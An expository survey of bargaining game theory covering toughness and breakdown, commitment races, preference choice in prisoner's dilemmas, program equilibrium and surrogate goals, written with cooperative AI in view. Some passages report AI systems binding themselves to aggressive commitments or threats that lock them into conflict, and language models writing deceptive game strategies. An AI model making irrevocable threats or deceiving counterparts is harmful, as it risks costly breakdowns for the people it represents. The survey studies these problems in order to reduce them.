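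So evolution can favour obstinacy without any waste, but tough behaviour can also survive when it is wasteful. In the two-stage demand game studied in Poulsen (2003), *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, it can waste almost all of the surplus. Poulsen (2004), in *On efficiency, tie-breaking rules and role allocation procedures in evolutionary bargaining*, found that the amount of waste can depend on what players do when they are indifferent between two options. Under some such rules, the waste approaches the entire surplus as the number of possible demands grows. The outcome can depend heavily on this small detail, which is a reason for caution about any general claim that evolution makes bargainers reasonable.

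### When toughness raises the risk of breakdown

In most negotiations, nobody knows exactly how far they can push. A model can capture this by letting each extra bit of toughness increase the chance of failure. Suppose two players choose levels of toughness t₁ and t₂ and divide any surplus in proportion to them. The probability of breakdown is t₁ + t₂. Player 1's expected payoff is then

(1 − t₁ − t₂) × t₁/(t₁ + t₂) = t₁/(t₁ + t₂) − t₁,

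and the best response to an opponent's toughness of t₂ is √t₂ − t₂.

If the opponent's toughness is fixed at 0.01, the player's best toughness is 0.09. The player gets nine tenths of the surplus but has a 10 per cent risk of losing it, so its expected payoff is 0.81. But an opponent who is free to respond would raise its toughness to 0.21. The player would then raise its own toughness, and so on until both settle at 1/4.

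| Toughness of players 1 and 2 | Chance of breakdown | Player 1's expected payoff | Player 2's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 2% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.09 and 0.01 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.09 and 0.21 | 30% | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 and 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At the end, each side still gets half of any deal, but half of the deals fail. Both sides would have been much better off staying at 0.01.

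Rasmusen's basic example is this model in different units. The probability of breakdown is total toughness divided by 12, and each player chooses a toughness of 3. He proves that an equal split is the only equilibrium for a wide class of such models. The tougher player gets a larger share, so he loses more if the deal fails and has less reason than the other player to become even tougher. The players are therefore in equilibrium only when their shares are equal.

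When there are more bargainers, each has a smaller share to lose if talks break down, and more of the loss falls on the others. In Rasmusen's example, the chance of breakdown rises from 50 per cent with two bargainers to 67 per cent with three and 90 per cent with ten.

Rasmusen also lets the players differ in their attitudes to risk. Against a fairly cautious opponent, an almost risk-neutral delegate gets about 56 per cent of the pie when there is a deal, while a delegate as cautious as the opponent gets 50 per cent. But the bolder delegate is tougher, the opponent becomes slightly tougher in response, and the chance of breakdown rises from 37 to 44 per cent. Allowing for breakdowns, the principal expects about 31 per cent of the pie with the bolder delegate and 32 per cent with the cautious one. In Nash's theory, a bolder delegate wins a larger share with no added risk of breakdown, but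 here the extra breakdowns cancel the gain.

Hidden information can also make toughness a disadvantage. In *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, Heifetz and Segev (2004) start from experiments in which people ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it. They suggest this habit could survive because it makes people visibly tougher bargainers. They show that, for a certain class of bargaining procedures, a population settles at a moderate degree of toughness.

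*Market Design with Endogenous Preferences* (Heifetz, Segev and Talley, 2004) gives an example, put here in dollars, in which a seller and a buyer each privately value an item at between $0 and $1,000, with every value equally likely. Each submits a sealed price, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. To get a better deal, the seller asks for more and the buyer offers less than they otherwise would, so they trade only if the item is worth at least $250 more to the buyer than to the seller.

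Now let each side become convinced that the item is worth more to keep, or less to buy, than it truly is. Everyone can see the size of this shift, but not the values themselves. Measured by their true values, this gives average profits per meeting, including meetings without a trade, of:

| | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side shifts | $70 | $70 |
| Only the seller shifts, by the best amount ($111) | $74 | $49 |
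| Both shift by the equilibrium amount ($100) | $54 | $54 |

With both shifts, they trade only if the item is worth at least $400 more to the buyer than to the seller, and the chance of a trade falls from 28 to 18 per cent. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but a limited one, because the shifts stop at $100. Beyond that, a player would lose more from missed trades than it gained in price.

Toughness is worthwhile in this model only if each side's average profit on a completed trade is less than a third of the range of possible values. In the example, the average profit is a quarter of the range, or $250. Under a procedure that allowed only the most profitable trades, each trade would be too valuable to risk losing by being tough.

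Subsidizing agreement also makes both sides tougher, because it gives them more to fight over. Without these biases, a subsidy of about $167 to each side per trade would bring about every worthwhile trade. Heifetz and colleagues calculate that once the two sides' toughness adjusts, the subsidy must be twice as large, and each side's shift grows from $100 to $167.

*A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences* (Little and Zeitzoff, 2017) applies similar reasoning to war. In the model, actors' feelings about conflict can differ from its material costs and benefits, and those who do better materially have more successors. Actors who are tougher than the material stakes justify get better bargains but also end up in wasteful conflict more often. Evolution still produces such biases, and they inevitably lead to some fighting. Toughness thus often both wins a larger share and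 causes breakdown, and the breakdowns persist because no individual gains by softening first.

### The advantage of moving first

In the model where toughness adds directly to the risk of breakdown, a player would gain nothing by committing first. They would still choose a toughness of 1/4 and expect a payoff of 1/4, even after anticipating the other's best response. Timing matters far more when a clash would be so bad that each side prefers to back down if the other will not.

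The standard example is the game of *chicken*, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. As a bargaining problem, it might look like this:

| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 insists |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 yields | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| Player 1 insists | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 should insist if player 2 yields and yield if player 2 insists. There are two equilibria in which one player insists and the other yields, and a third in which each insists with 60 per cent probability. In the third, both insist 36 per cent of the time, and each player's average payoff is 3.2.

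In chicken, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver must. A principal can make a similar commitment by appointing a delegate who would rather crash than yield. If the other principal sees this before choosing a delegate, the first gets 8. If both appoint such delegates without knowing the other's choice, both get nothing. In the firms' quantity game, an owner wanted an aggressive manager whatever the other owner did, but in chicken a principal does worse by appointing an aggressive delegate when the other already has one. The benefit therefore goes to whoever commits first.

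Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that advanced AI systems might be drawn into a race to commit first. He considers agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences and don't care, for instance, whether somebody bullied them into a bad position. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and will itself give in to credible threats. It therefore does best to commit itself before it learns what the others have committed to.

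An agent comes first in this race if it commits before working out what the other will do, even if it acts later in time. An agent that studies its opponent first may discover a commitment to which it can only submit, so careful thought can put it at a disadvantage. This pressures agents to commit early, when they know least about the world and each other.

Kokotajlo thinks this could be more dangerous for machines than for people. People can rarely bind themselves for life, and in everyday disputes they have reputations to protect. A machine might bind itself by altering its code. He imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but disagree about what counts as bullying. For one, it is asking for more than the Nash bargaining solution. For the other, it is asking for more than the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives both sides the same fraction of the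 most they could have hoped for. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

Even a small difference between the standards could cause breakdown. In the tariff example, with a risk-averse country and a risk-neutral EU, the Nash solution is a tariff of 0.33 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is about 0.38. If each side had irrevocably committed to the standard that favours it, they would fail to agree, even though both prefer either tariff to no agreement.

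Kokotajlo is unsure how serious the problem is, and some critics reply that sensible agents would not submit in the way he describes. Suppose two people have $10 to divide, and the first demands $6 when the second thinks $5 is fair. The second can accept with a probability just under 5/6, so the first gets slightly less than $5 on average. Someone who foresees this would do better to ask for $5, so they have no reason to commit to demanding more. If someone does demand $6, the deal fails about one time in six, which is far less often than if the second person always refused.

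However, this policy deters only agents who take it into account. An agent that bound itself to demanding $6 before considering how others would respond will keep demanding it, and deals will sometimes fail. It may have done so because it feared losing bargaining power if it stopped to consider compromise, as the argument for racing suggests. The policy also assumes that the parties roughly agree on what is fair. If each thinks it is owed $6 of the $10 and applies the policy to the other's demand, a third of the demands will fail.

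A second reply is that aggressive commitments help an agent only if most opponents will yield. An agent that expects many opponents to resist would be committing itself to a series of fights. Ellingsen's model partly supports this, because greedy agents fail in a population that insists on half. But his agents may recognise each other's strategies, and an equal split gives them an obvious standard, while Kokotajlo's AI systems lack both advantages. A more modest suggestion is that agents should avoid studying particular opponents until they have settled on a good general policy for bargaining, which would remove some of the temptation to race to commit first. Others have looked for ways to make clashes less harmful.

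### What limits escalation

Bargaining breaks down less often when the risk of breakdown rises more steeply with toughness. Rasmusen varies the model of breakdown by raising total toughness to a power k, so that a little toughness adds almost no risk but the risk then climbs quickly. The players still split the pie equally, and the chance of breakdown becomes 1/(k + 1). It falls from 50 per cent when k is 1 to 33 per cent when k is 2 and about 17 per cent when k is 5.

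The possibility that a commitment will fail has a less straightforward effect. A negotiator might take a public stand, then get an excuse to abandon it from new evidence. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) gives the example of a country that commits to a position in climate talks before new figures on its emissions undermine the case for it.

Suppose two sides bargaining over a pie each try to bind themselves to a claim, and each attempt independently succeeds with probability q. If only one succeeds, the other accepts what is left. If both fail, they split the pie equally. If both succeed and their claims add up to more than the pie, there is no deal.

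Start with both sides trying to commit to half. One could try to claim everything instead, which would pay off if its own attempt succeeded and the other's failed. Its expected share would change from 1/2 to

1/2 + q/2 − q²,

which is an improvement whenever q is below 1/2. Unreliable commitments therefore encourage greed, because the other side's resistance will probably collapse. If q is 0.4 and both claim everything, they clash 16 per cent of the time and each expects 0.42. With more reliable commitments, claiming half becomes an equilibrium, but claiming everything remains one too, and its results are far worse. At q = 0.9, the two sides would clash 81 per cent of the time.

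The economist Vincent Crawford reached a similar result in 1982. According to Miettinen and Vanberg's summary, when commitments are unlikely enough to succeed, both sides attempt aggressive, incompatible commitments in the only equilibrium. So the chance of failure limits the damage from each attempt, but it also leads both sides to demand more.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen found in 2008 that a small charge for trying to commit can make an impasse considerably more likely and more costly. The example with two claims suggests why. If the other side is claiming half, a player can get half without committing, and so avoid the charge. Players therefore have no reason to pay for a moderate commitment, though they may still pay for a greedy one. In 2014 Ellingsen and Miettinen extended their analysis to negotiations that can continue indefinitely.

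A large enough charge stops the escalation. When q is 1/2, trying to claim everything raises a player's expected share by an eighth of the pie if the other side also tries, and by a quarter if it doesn't. If the charge is between an eighth and a quarter of the pie, only one side is willing to try, and if it is higher, neither is.

Uncertainty also restrains bargainers, though not always enough to prevent conflict. Ellingsen finds that when the size of the pie is sufficiently uncertain, flexible agents survive alongside obstinate ones, because a fixed demand may exceed the size of the pie. But flexible opponents make greedy demands profitable again, so some deals still fail. Uncertainty about the opponent can restrain toughness more effectively. In the take-it-or-leave-it ultimatum game, Poulsen finds that evolution eliminates responders who are committed to rejecting low offers, unless the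 proposer can directly see the commitment.

The voting rule can also remove the reward for toughness. Miettinen and Vanberg model a group of three or more dividing something among themselves. In each round, members can try to bind themselves to reject any offer below a threshold, then a randomly chosen member makes a proposal and the others vote. If the decision must be unanimous, there is always an equilibrium with wasteful delay, and an efficient one exists only if the group is small enough and commitments are likely enough to hold. If the decision needs the consent of all but one member, or of any smaller majority, every equilibrium is efficient, because a proposer can leave out a member who demands too much and members compete to be included.

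## Can chosen preferences produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma?

In the quantity game, the owners created a prisoner's dilemma by hiring aggressive managers. If the players' true payoffs already form a prisoner's dilemma, choosing objectives that differ from those payoffs might instead let them cooperate.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player gets the *temptation* T for defecting against a cooperator, the *reward* R if both cooperate, the *punishment* P if both defect, and the *sucker's payoff* S for cooperating with a defector. These payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S, so a player who pursues its true payoff always defects.

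| | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Game B | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Both games are prisoner's dilemmas, but a moderate concern for the other player can sustain cooperation only in game A.

### How much kindness is enough?

As before, a player adopts an objective that adds w times the other player's payoff to its own. Suppose w = 0.5 in game A. If the other player cooperates, this player values cooperating at 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 and defecting at 6, so it cooperates. If the other player defects, this player values cooperating at 0.5 × 6 = 3 and defecting at 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5, so it defects.

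This makes the objective safe to adopt. A selfish player always defects, so the caring player defects against it and gets 3, the same as it would have got by being selfish. It can get 5 against another caring player.

However, mutual defection is still an equilibrium between two caring players. Each cooperates only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to cooperate. When players choose their objectives, it is also still an equilibrium for both to choose selfishness, because a player whose opponent is selfish gets 3 whether it cares or not.

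In game B, a player needs a weight w of at least 2/3 to cooperate with a cooperator, since 3 + 3w must be at least 5. But any weight above 1/4 makes the player cooperate with a defector, since 5w is then more than 1 + w. A player whose weight is high enough to return cooperation therefore also cooperates with defectors, so a selfish opponent can defect and get 5 while the player gets 0. A player with a weight between 1/4 and 2/3 defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors.

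In general, a player cooperates with a cooperator if R + wR ≥ T + wS, and defects against a defector if P + wP > S + wT. Its weight must therefore satisfy

(T − R)/(R − S) ≤ w < (P − S)/(T − P).

Multiplying out shows that such a weight exists only if

T − R < P − S.

The condition is that a player gains less by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector. Game A meets it, with gains of 1 and 3 respectively, but game B, with gains of 2 and 1, does not. The condition is a version of strategic complements, because a player gives up less by cooperating when the other cooperates too. This agrees with the slope rule, under which kindness benefits a player when actions are complements.

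Many everyday dilemmas fall just outside the condition. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example in which two charitable funds each have $10,000 to give away. Each fund values a dollar spent on global warming at 2, whichever fund spends it, and a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3. It doesn't value cleaning the other town's streets. In units of 10,000, the payoffs are T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 2. A fund gains exactly 1 by spending on its own streets, whatever the other does, so no weight on the other fund's payoff makes it both cooperate with a cooperator and strictly prefer to defect against a defector. The same is true whenever cooperating means giving up a fixed amount to give the other player a fixed benefit.

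### Penalties and fragile cooperation

Wolpert and colleagues find the same condition in their persona model, where each player chooses between selfishness and a fixed degree of concern for the other. Random play and anti-rationality, which helped players in their earlier examples, fail in the prisoner's dilemma. Both commit a player to behaviour that does not depend on what the other does, so the other defects. A "saint" who cares only about the other player's payoff fails for the same reason.

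The model also has a surprising implication for policy. Suppose both players in game A can adopt a weight of 0.8, which is enough to sustain cooperation, and a well-meaning authority imposes a penalty of 0.7 on anyone who defects. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 5.3, still more than the 5 from mutual cooperation, and mutual defection yields 2.3.

The charge also lowers the payoff from retaliating. Against a defector, a caring player now values cooperating at 0.8 × 5.3 = 4.24 and defecting at 1.8 × 2.3 = 4.14, so it cooperates. Before the charge, it would have valued these at 4.8 and 5.4 and defected. A selfish player can therefore defect against a caring one and get 5.3. Each player now does better by being selfish, whichever preferences the other chooses, so both end up with 2.3 instead of 5.

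Psychologists and economists use the term *crowding out* for incentives that reduce the behaviour they reward. Explanations often appeal to different kinds of moral feeling, but Wolpert and colleagues explain the effect using only self-interested choices of persona. Their result depends on each player having only one degree of kindness available. With the charge in place, a weight of 0.5 would still sustain cooperation. A charge above 1 would remove the temptation to defect against a cooperator, so in this example only charges between 0.6 and 1 reduce cooperation.

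Wolpert and colleagues also find a trade-off between how much players gain by cooperating and how robust their cooperation is. They measure robustness by how strongly a caring player prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and how strongly it prefers to defect against a defector. If the player's weights on its own and the other's payoff add up to one, these two margins always total R + P − T − S. Varying the punishment in game A shows the trade-off.

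| Payoff from mutual defection | Gain from cooperating | Two margins together | Weights that can sustain cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | From 0.2 to just under 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | From 0.2 to just under 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | From 0.2 to just under 0.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | None |

So the worse mutual defection is, the more the players gain by avoiding it, and the more easily a small change in payoffs or a misunderstanding can undo their cooperation. This trade-off does not always hold. If the reward in game A rises from 5 to 5.5, the gain and the combined margin both grow by 0.5. Wolpert and colleagues prove an upper limit on the sum of the gain and the two margins.

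They also assume that players are optimistic, meaning that when a pair of adopted objectives has several equilibria, each player considers only the one that is best for itself. Mutual defection can still be an equilibrium, but the players don't consider it.

### Kindness that works in any prisoner's dilemma

Altruistic weights fail to produce cooperation in game B, but another fixed kind of objective can. *Moral Prisoners*, an informal essay on players who choose their own utility functions, proposes a distaste for being the only one to defect. If a player in game B feels a loss of 3 whenever it defects against a cooperator, defecting is then worth 2 to it, less than the 3 it gets by cooperating, so it cooperates. Against a defector its payoffs are unchanged, and it still defects because it prefers 1 to 0.

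A strong enough distaste for exploiting a cooperator makes cooperation possible in any prisoner's dilemma, because it lowers only the payoff from defecting while the other player cooperates. Giving weight to the other player's payoff also makes a player reluctant to retaliate. The essay stresses that the change in preferences must be credible, like any other commitment. Even when it is, two players with this distaste will defect if each expects the other to.

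An objective with no preferences at all can also support cooperation. Suppose two players become indifferent to what happens. Every move is then a best response, so it is an equilibrium for them to cooperate with each other and defect against anyone who is not indifferent. Neither would want to switch to another objective, because the other player would then defect. But it is equally an equilibrium for two indifferent players to defect against each other. Wolpert and colleagues prove that if indifference is available, almost any outcome can arise this way, as long as every player gets at least what it could secure however the others tried to limit its payoff. This does not greatly concern them, because the effort of working out and signalling a persona already limits how many personas real people can choose from. Indifference does not itself make a player treat like-minded players well and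 others badly, but an objective can be written to do so directly.

### Objectives that depend on the other player's objective

A *conditional objective* depends on which objective the other side has adopted. For example, a player in game B might weigh both players' payoffs equally if the other player has this same objective, and consider only its own payoff otherwise. Two players with this objective both care about their total payoff, which is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Both therefore cooperate, whatever they expect of each other. The table gives their true payoffs.

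| | Other player is selfish | Other player is conditionally kind |
|---|---|---|
| Player is selfish | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Player is conditionally kind | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Strong concern for the other player was dangerous in game B because selfish players could exploit it. Here, selfish players never receive that concern, so they cannot exploit it. Conditional kindness is never worse than selfishness in this table and is sometimes better. Two selfish players are still in equilibrium because neither gains by changing alone.

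Delegates can also cooperate conditionally. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) imagine a divorcing couple who can each hire a tough lawyer or a flexible one. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer but is aggressive towards a tough one. If the couple face a prisoner's dilemma, hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good for each spouse as hiring a tough one, whatever the other does, because hiring a tough lawyer would make the other side's flexible lawyer aggressive.

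The lawyers must respond to each other's *type* rather than each other's actions, or the outcome may be undefined. If both players promise to match the other's action, both cooperating and both defecting are consistent with their promises. If one promises to match and the other to do the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both promises. Similarly, two shops cannot both keep a promise to undercut any competitor by $50. Kalai and colleagues avoid this circularity by treating each commitment as a device with a definite response to every device the other side might choose. Their players can also opt out, in which case no device can distinguish between their moves.

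Ordinary pay contracts can make delegates respond to each other, though less directly. In the quantity game, each firm earns 450 if both produce 15, but 400 if their managers maximise profit. Suppose each owner promises its manager a fixed bonus for a profit of at least 450 and nothing for less. The managers can then both earn the bonus only if each produces 15.

If firm 2's owner instead tells its manager to maximise profit, firm 1's manager still earns the bonus in only one equilibrium, where firm 1 produces 30, firm 2 produces 15, and firm 2 earns just 225. This would deter firm 2's owner from making that change, but a manager who cannot reach the target has no reason to prefer one output to another, so less cooperative equilibria also remain.

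Fershtman and colleagues prove a stronger result about contracts. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. If everyone knows the contracts, every Pareto-optimal outcome can become the only equilibrium of the delegation game, even when delegates must play an equilibrium after any choice of contracts, not just the expected one. According to Kalai and colleagues, however, the theorem applies only to outcomes that players reach without randomising and that improve on an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. The prisoner's dilemma qualifies, but the theorem does not apply to games where players must randomise to be in equilibrium.

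### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can respond to each other especially precisely because each can read the other's instructions as text. In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. For the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz proposes a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

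If both players submit this program, both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, even a program that always cooperates, the other player's program defects. In game B, the player who deviated then gets at most 1 instead of 3. The two copies therefore form a *program equilibrium*, a set of programs in which no player gains by submitting a different one. Conitzer and Oesterheld trace the copy-checking idea back to work by R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988.

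Tennenholtz extends the idea to every game with finitely many players and moves. Each player has a *threat point*, the most it can get when the others try to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma this is P, because a player can always defect against a defector. To reach a set of average payoffs that gives everyone at least their threat point, the players all submit the same program, which contains a part for each player. If all the programs match, each plays its part. If one player's program differs, the others hold that player to its threat point, so nobody can gain by deviating.

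Game theorists call such a result a *folk theorem*, a name they first used for similar results about indefinitely repeated games. In those games, players can punish a defection in later rounds. Programs allow punishment in a single round, because each program can respond to the other's text before either player moves.

Tennenholtz's programs can randomise, but only independently of each other, so they cannot achieve some payoffs. Kalai and colleagues give an example in which two players each choose to fight or relinquish. They get 2 each if both fight and nothing if both relinquish. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. The best arrangement that treats them equally is to toss a coin for who fights, which gives each an average of 5. If they randomise independently, the most that both can average is 3.125, which they get by each fighting five eighths of the time.

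Kalai and colleagues replace the coin with numbers that the players choose themselves. Each player secretly writes down 1 or 2. Player 1 gets the outcome it prefers if the numbers match, and player 2 does if they differ. If either player picks at random, both outcomes are equally likely whatever the other writes, so neither can rig the result. They prove that two players using devices that combine such lotteries with threats can reach any average payoffs that are possible in the game and give each player at least its threat-point payoff. A single set of devices covers all of these outcomes.

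Commitments can also carry information. In another of their examples, a treasure is at player 1's home, at player 2's home or in a third place, with equal probability. Each player knows only whether it is at their own home. They cannot talk, and both must go to the treasure to dig it up. Without commitments, they can succeed at most two thirds of the time.

Each player now chooses between two devices. A stubborn device always goes to its owner's home. A flexible device goes to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if the other device is also flexible. If each player chooses the stubborn device when the treasure is at their own home and the flexible device otherwise, they always find it.

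Most of this literature assumes that the players know one another's payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds devices that disclose private information only under specified conditions, and proves a folk theorem for them. In the sealed-price bargaining example, such a device might let a seller reveal the item's value only to a buyer who is committed to not exploiting that information.

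### Recognising a partner that is not a copy

Tennenholtz's program defects against any program whose text differs from its own, so two versions that differ only in spacing defect against each other. The charitable funds might have this problem if each used AI software with code for its own causes. Researchers have therefore looked for programs that respond to what the other program does, however it is written.

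In one approach, from *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022), a program defects unless it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Nobody can exploit this program, because it cooperates only if it finds a proof, and a sound proof guarantees that the other program cooperates.

The outcome for two copies is less obvious, since each can cooperate only after proving that the other will. If a short enough proof of the statement "both programs cooperate" existed, both programs would find it and cooperate, making the statement true. Under *Löb's theorem*, a result in mathematical logic, a formal system that can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable can also prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, and both programs find it and cooperate if the length limit is high enough.

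The same logic can also lead to defection. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies with a high enough limit on proof length both defect, even though the rule sounds more generous, because the statement "both programs defect" is self-fulfilling in the same way. With a limit of ten characters, the program cooperates even with one that always defects, because proving that the other will defect takes more than ten characters. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since put the theory of such length-limited programs into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

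Proofs about the other program are difficult or impossible to find when it is something like a large neural network, so it may be easier just to run it. But if each program begins by running the other, neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this by having the program cooperate unconditionally a small fraction of the time, typically 1 per cent. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies its move.

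When two copies of Oesterheld's program meet, each simulation may start another, but each has a 1 per cent chance of stopping the chain. The last one cooperates, so all the others do too. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program defects 99 per cent of the time. In game B, the defector averages 1.04, less than the 3 it could get by cooperating. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

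With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, which would each simulate two more, and the number of simulations could grow without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) avoids this by giving every program the same sequence of random numbers. The programs all use the sequence to determine how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game to simulate, so they stop together. With shared random numbers, simulation can support any achievable payoffs that give every player more than its threat point.

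Cooper and colleagues show that programs that simulate each other cannot always sustain cooperation if the random choices in a simulation can differ from those in actual play. In their example, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. The first pirate can get 14 by defecting, unless both of the others hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose he submits a program that defects at random three quarters of the time. The others' simulations show a defection at most three quarters of the time, and not always when he actually defects, so sometimes he defects and at least one of the others doesn't hire a lawyer. However they choose to punish him, he averages at least 10.66, so cooperation by all three is not an equilibrium.

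A more recent approach replaces code with ordinary language. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) wrote nine strategies as short documents and used an AI model to judge what each pair implied. One player, the dictator, could either share an endowment equally or take it all. Every strategy played both roles against every other. As with the charitable funds, sharing costs the dictator the same amount whatever the other strategy does.

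The seven conditional strategies took the top seven places. The strategy that always shared came eighth, and the one that always took came last because only the unconditional sharer gave it anything. The winner shared if and only if the other strategy would share with it. When this strategy meets itself, mutual sharing and mutual taking both fit the rule, and the AI model interpreted it as sharing. Because a model reads for meaning, small differences in wording are harmless, but it can misread a cooperative strategy as a hostile one.

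In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for games in which the programs can read each other, and found both cooperative and deceptive strategies. Players may see only part of each other's programs. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium, and cooperation was also more common when successful programs spread.

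### Which agreement do the players reach?

The folk theorems show that cooperation is one of many possible outcomes, not that it will occur. Duclaux and colleagues note that mutual defection is also a program equilibrium, because if one player submits a program that always defects, the other can do no better than to defect too.

Some of the other outcomes are very unequal. In game A, suppose both players submit the same program, in which player 2 always cooperates and player 1 defects 40 per cent of the time. If the two programs differ, each defects. Player 1 averages 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.4, and player 2 averages 0.6 × 5 = 3. The threat of defection sustains this outcome, as it does equal cooperation, because player 2 would get at most 3 by submitting any other program.

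Moving first is therefore an advantage again. If player 1 can publish a binding program before player 2 chooses, it can demand to defect 39 per cent of the time. Player 2 accepts because it gets 3.05 by submitting a matching program and no more than 3 otherwise. If each player publishes a program making this demand before seeing the other's, the programs don't match, so both players defect and each gets 3.

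Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They would be unlikely to pick the same contract in silence, but could probably do so after a non-binding conversation. Talking helps most when both want the same contract, since otherwise they still have to bargain. Kalai and colleagues also suggest offering only devices that lead to efficient or fair outcomes, but somebody would then have to decide what counts as fair.

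Even players who favour cooperation may disagree about whom it should include. One strategy in Glass's tournament did not share with anyone who was generous to exploiters. Another treated each opponent as that opponent would treat someone who always shares. The first strategy would take everything from someone who always shares, even with exploiters, so the second took everything from the first. The first, in turn, did not share with the second. Both strategies were punishing what their own rules classed as uncooperative behaviour.

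## Can parties keep their leverage and make conflict less costly?

Most ways of preventing breakdown require somebody to claim less, but parties can also keep their demands and change what happens when those demands clash. One way is for a principal to give its delegate a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that the principal itself does not care about. Anyone who wants to pressure the delegate can then threaten that goal, and the principal loses little if they carry out the threat.

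Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. The post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, describes an agent called Alice who fears that someone will threaten to kill her unless she pays. She makes herself care intensely about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across from existing. The extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead, and if Alice refuses to pay and he carries out that threat, she survives.

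### One threat, before and after

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché, Sondej and colleagues, 2026) describes a restaurant owner, David, who refuses to buy a listing from a fraudulent business directory. The company threatens to spread damaging rumours about him. Suppose the listing costs $300, and spreading the rumours would cost the company $100 and David $1,000. A software agent answers for David and gives in 40 per cent of the time, because a target that always paid would attract more demands. If the agent refuses, the company spreads the rumours. On average, the company gains 0.4 × $300 − 0.6 × $100 = $60, and David loses 0.4 × $300 + 0.6 × $1,000 = $720.

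David now gives his agent a surrogate goal of preventing the company from burning its own money. The agent minds the company burning $99 exactly as much as it minds the rumours, so it again gives in 40 per cent of the time. Burning $99 is slightly cheaper for the company than spreading rumours and works just as well as a threat, so the company threatens to do that instead. Its average gain is now $60.60. David pays the $300 as often as before, but a refusal no longer costs him anything, so his average loss falls to $120.

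This works only if the agent concedes as readily to the new threat as to the old one.

| Threat to burn $99 | Agent gives in | Company's average gain | David's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cares too little | 20% | −$19 | $60 |
| Agent cares equally | 40% | $61 | $120 |
| Agent cares too much | 70% | $180 | $210 |

If the agent cares too little, the company never makes the threat in the first row. It goes back to rumours, which still earn it $60, and David loses $720 as before. If the agent cares too much, David still does better against this company, but he attracts others. A company that would have to spend $250 to carry out either threat would previously have lost $30 on average by threatening David, so it had no reason to bother him. Once the agent gives in 70 per cent of the time, that company gains $135 and David loses $210.

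*Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) treats the threat as a bargaining problem. Let T be the harm to the target, C the cost to the threatener and α the credibility of the threat, from 0 to 1. If the target pays R to avoid the threat, the Nash solution maximises (αT − R)(αC + R), which gives

R = α(T − C)/2.

With a fully credible threat and David's figures, the payment is $450. It rises by 50 cents for each dollar cut from the cost of carrying out the surrogate threat, and by 50 cents for each dollar by which the agent exaggerates the harm.

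The target would therefore like to make the surrogate threat only slightly more attractive than the original. But Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually don't know exactly how the two threats compare. The comparison can also change, for instance if better mining made platinum spheres cheap to make. An advantage of burning money is that its cost can change with the cost of the original threat.

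A threatener might also attack both goals at once to raise the stakes. Baumann's first post suggests a surrogate goal with no upper limit, such as preventing larger and larger spheres, so that a threatener who wants to be more frightening can threaten to create a bigger sphere instead.

### Surrogate goals in language models

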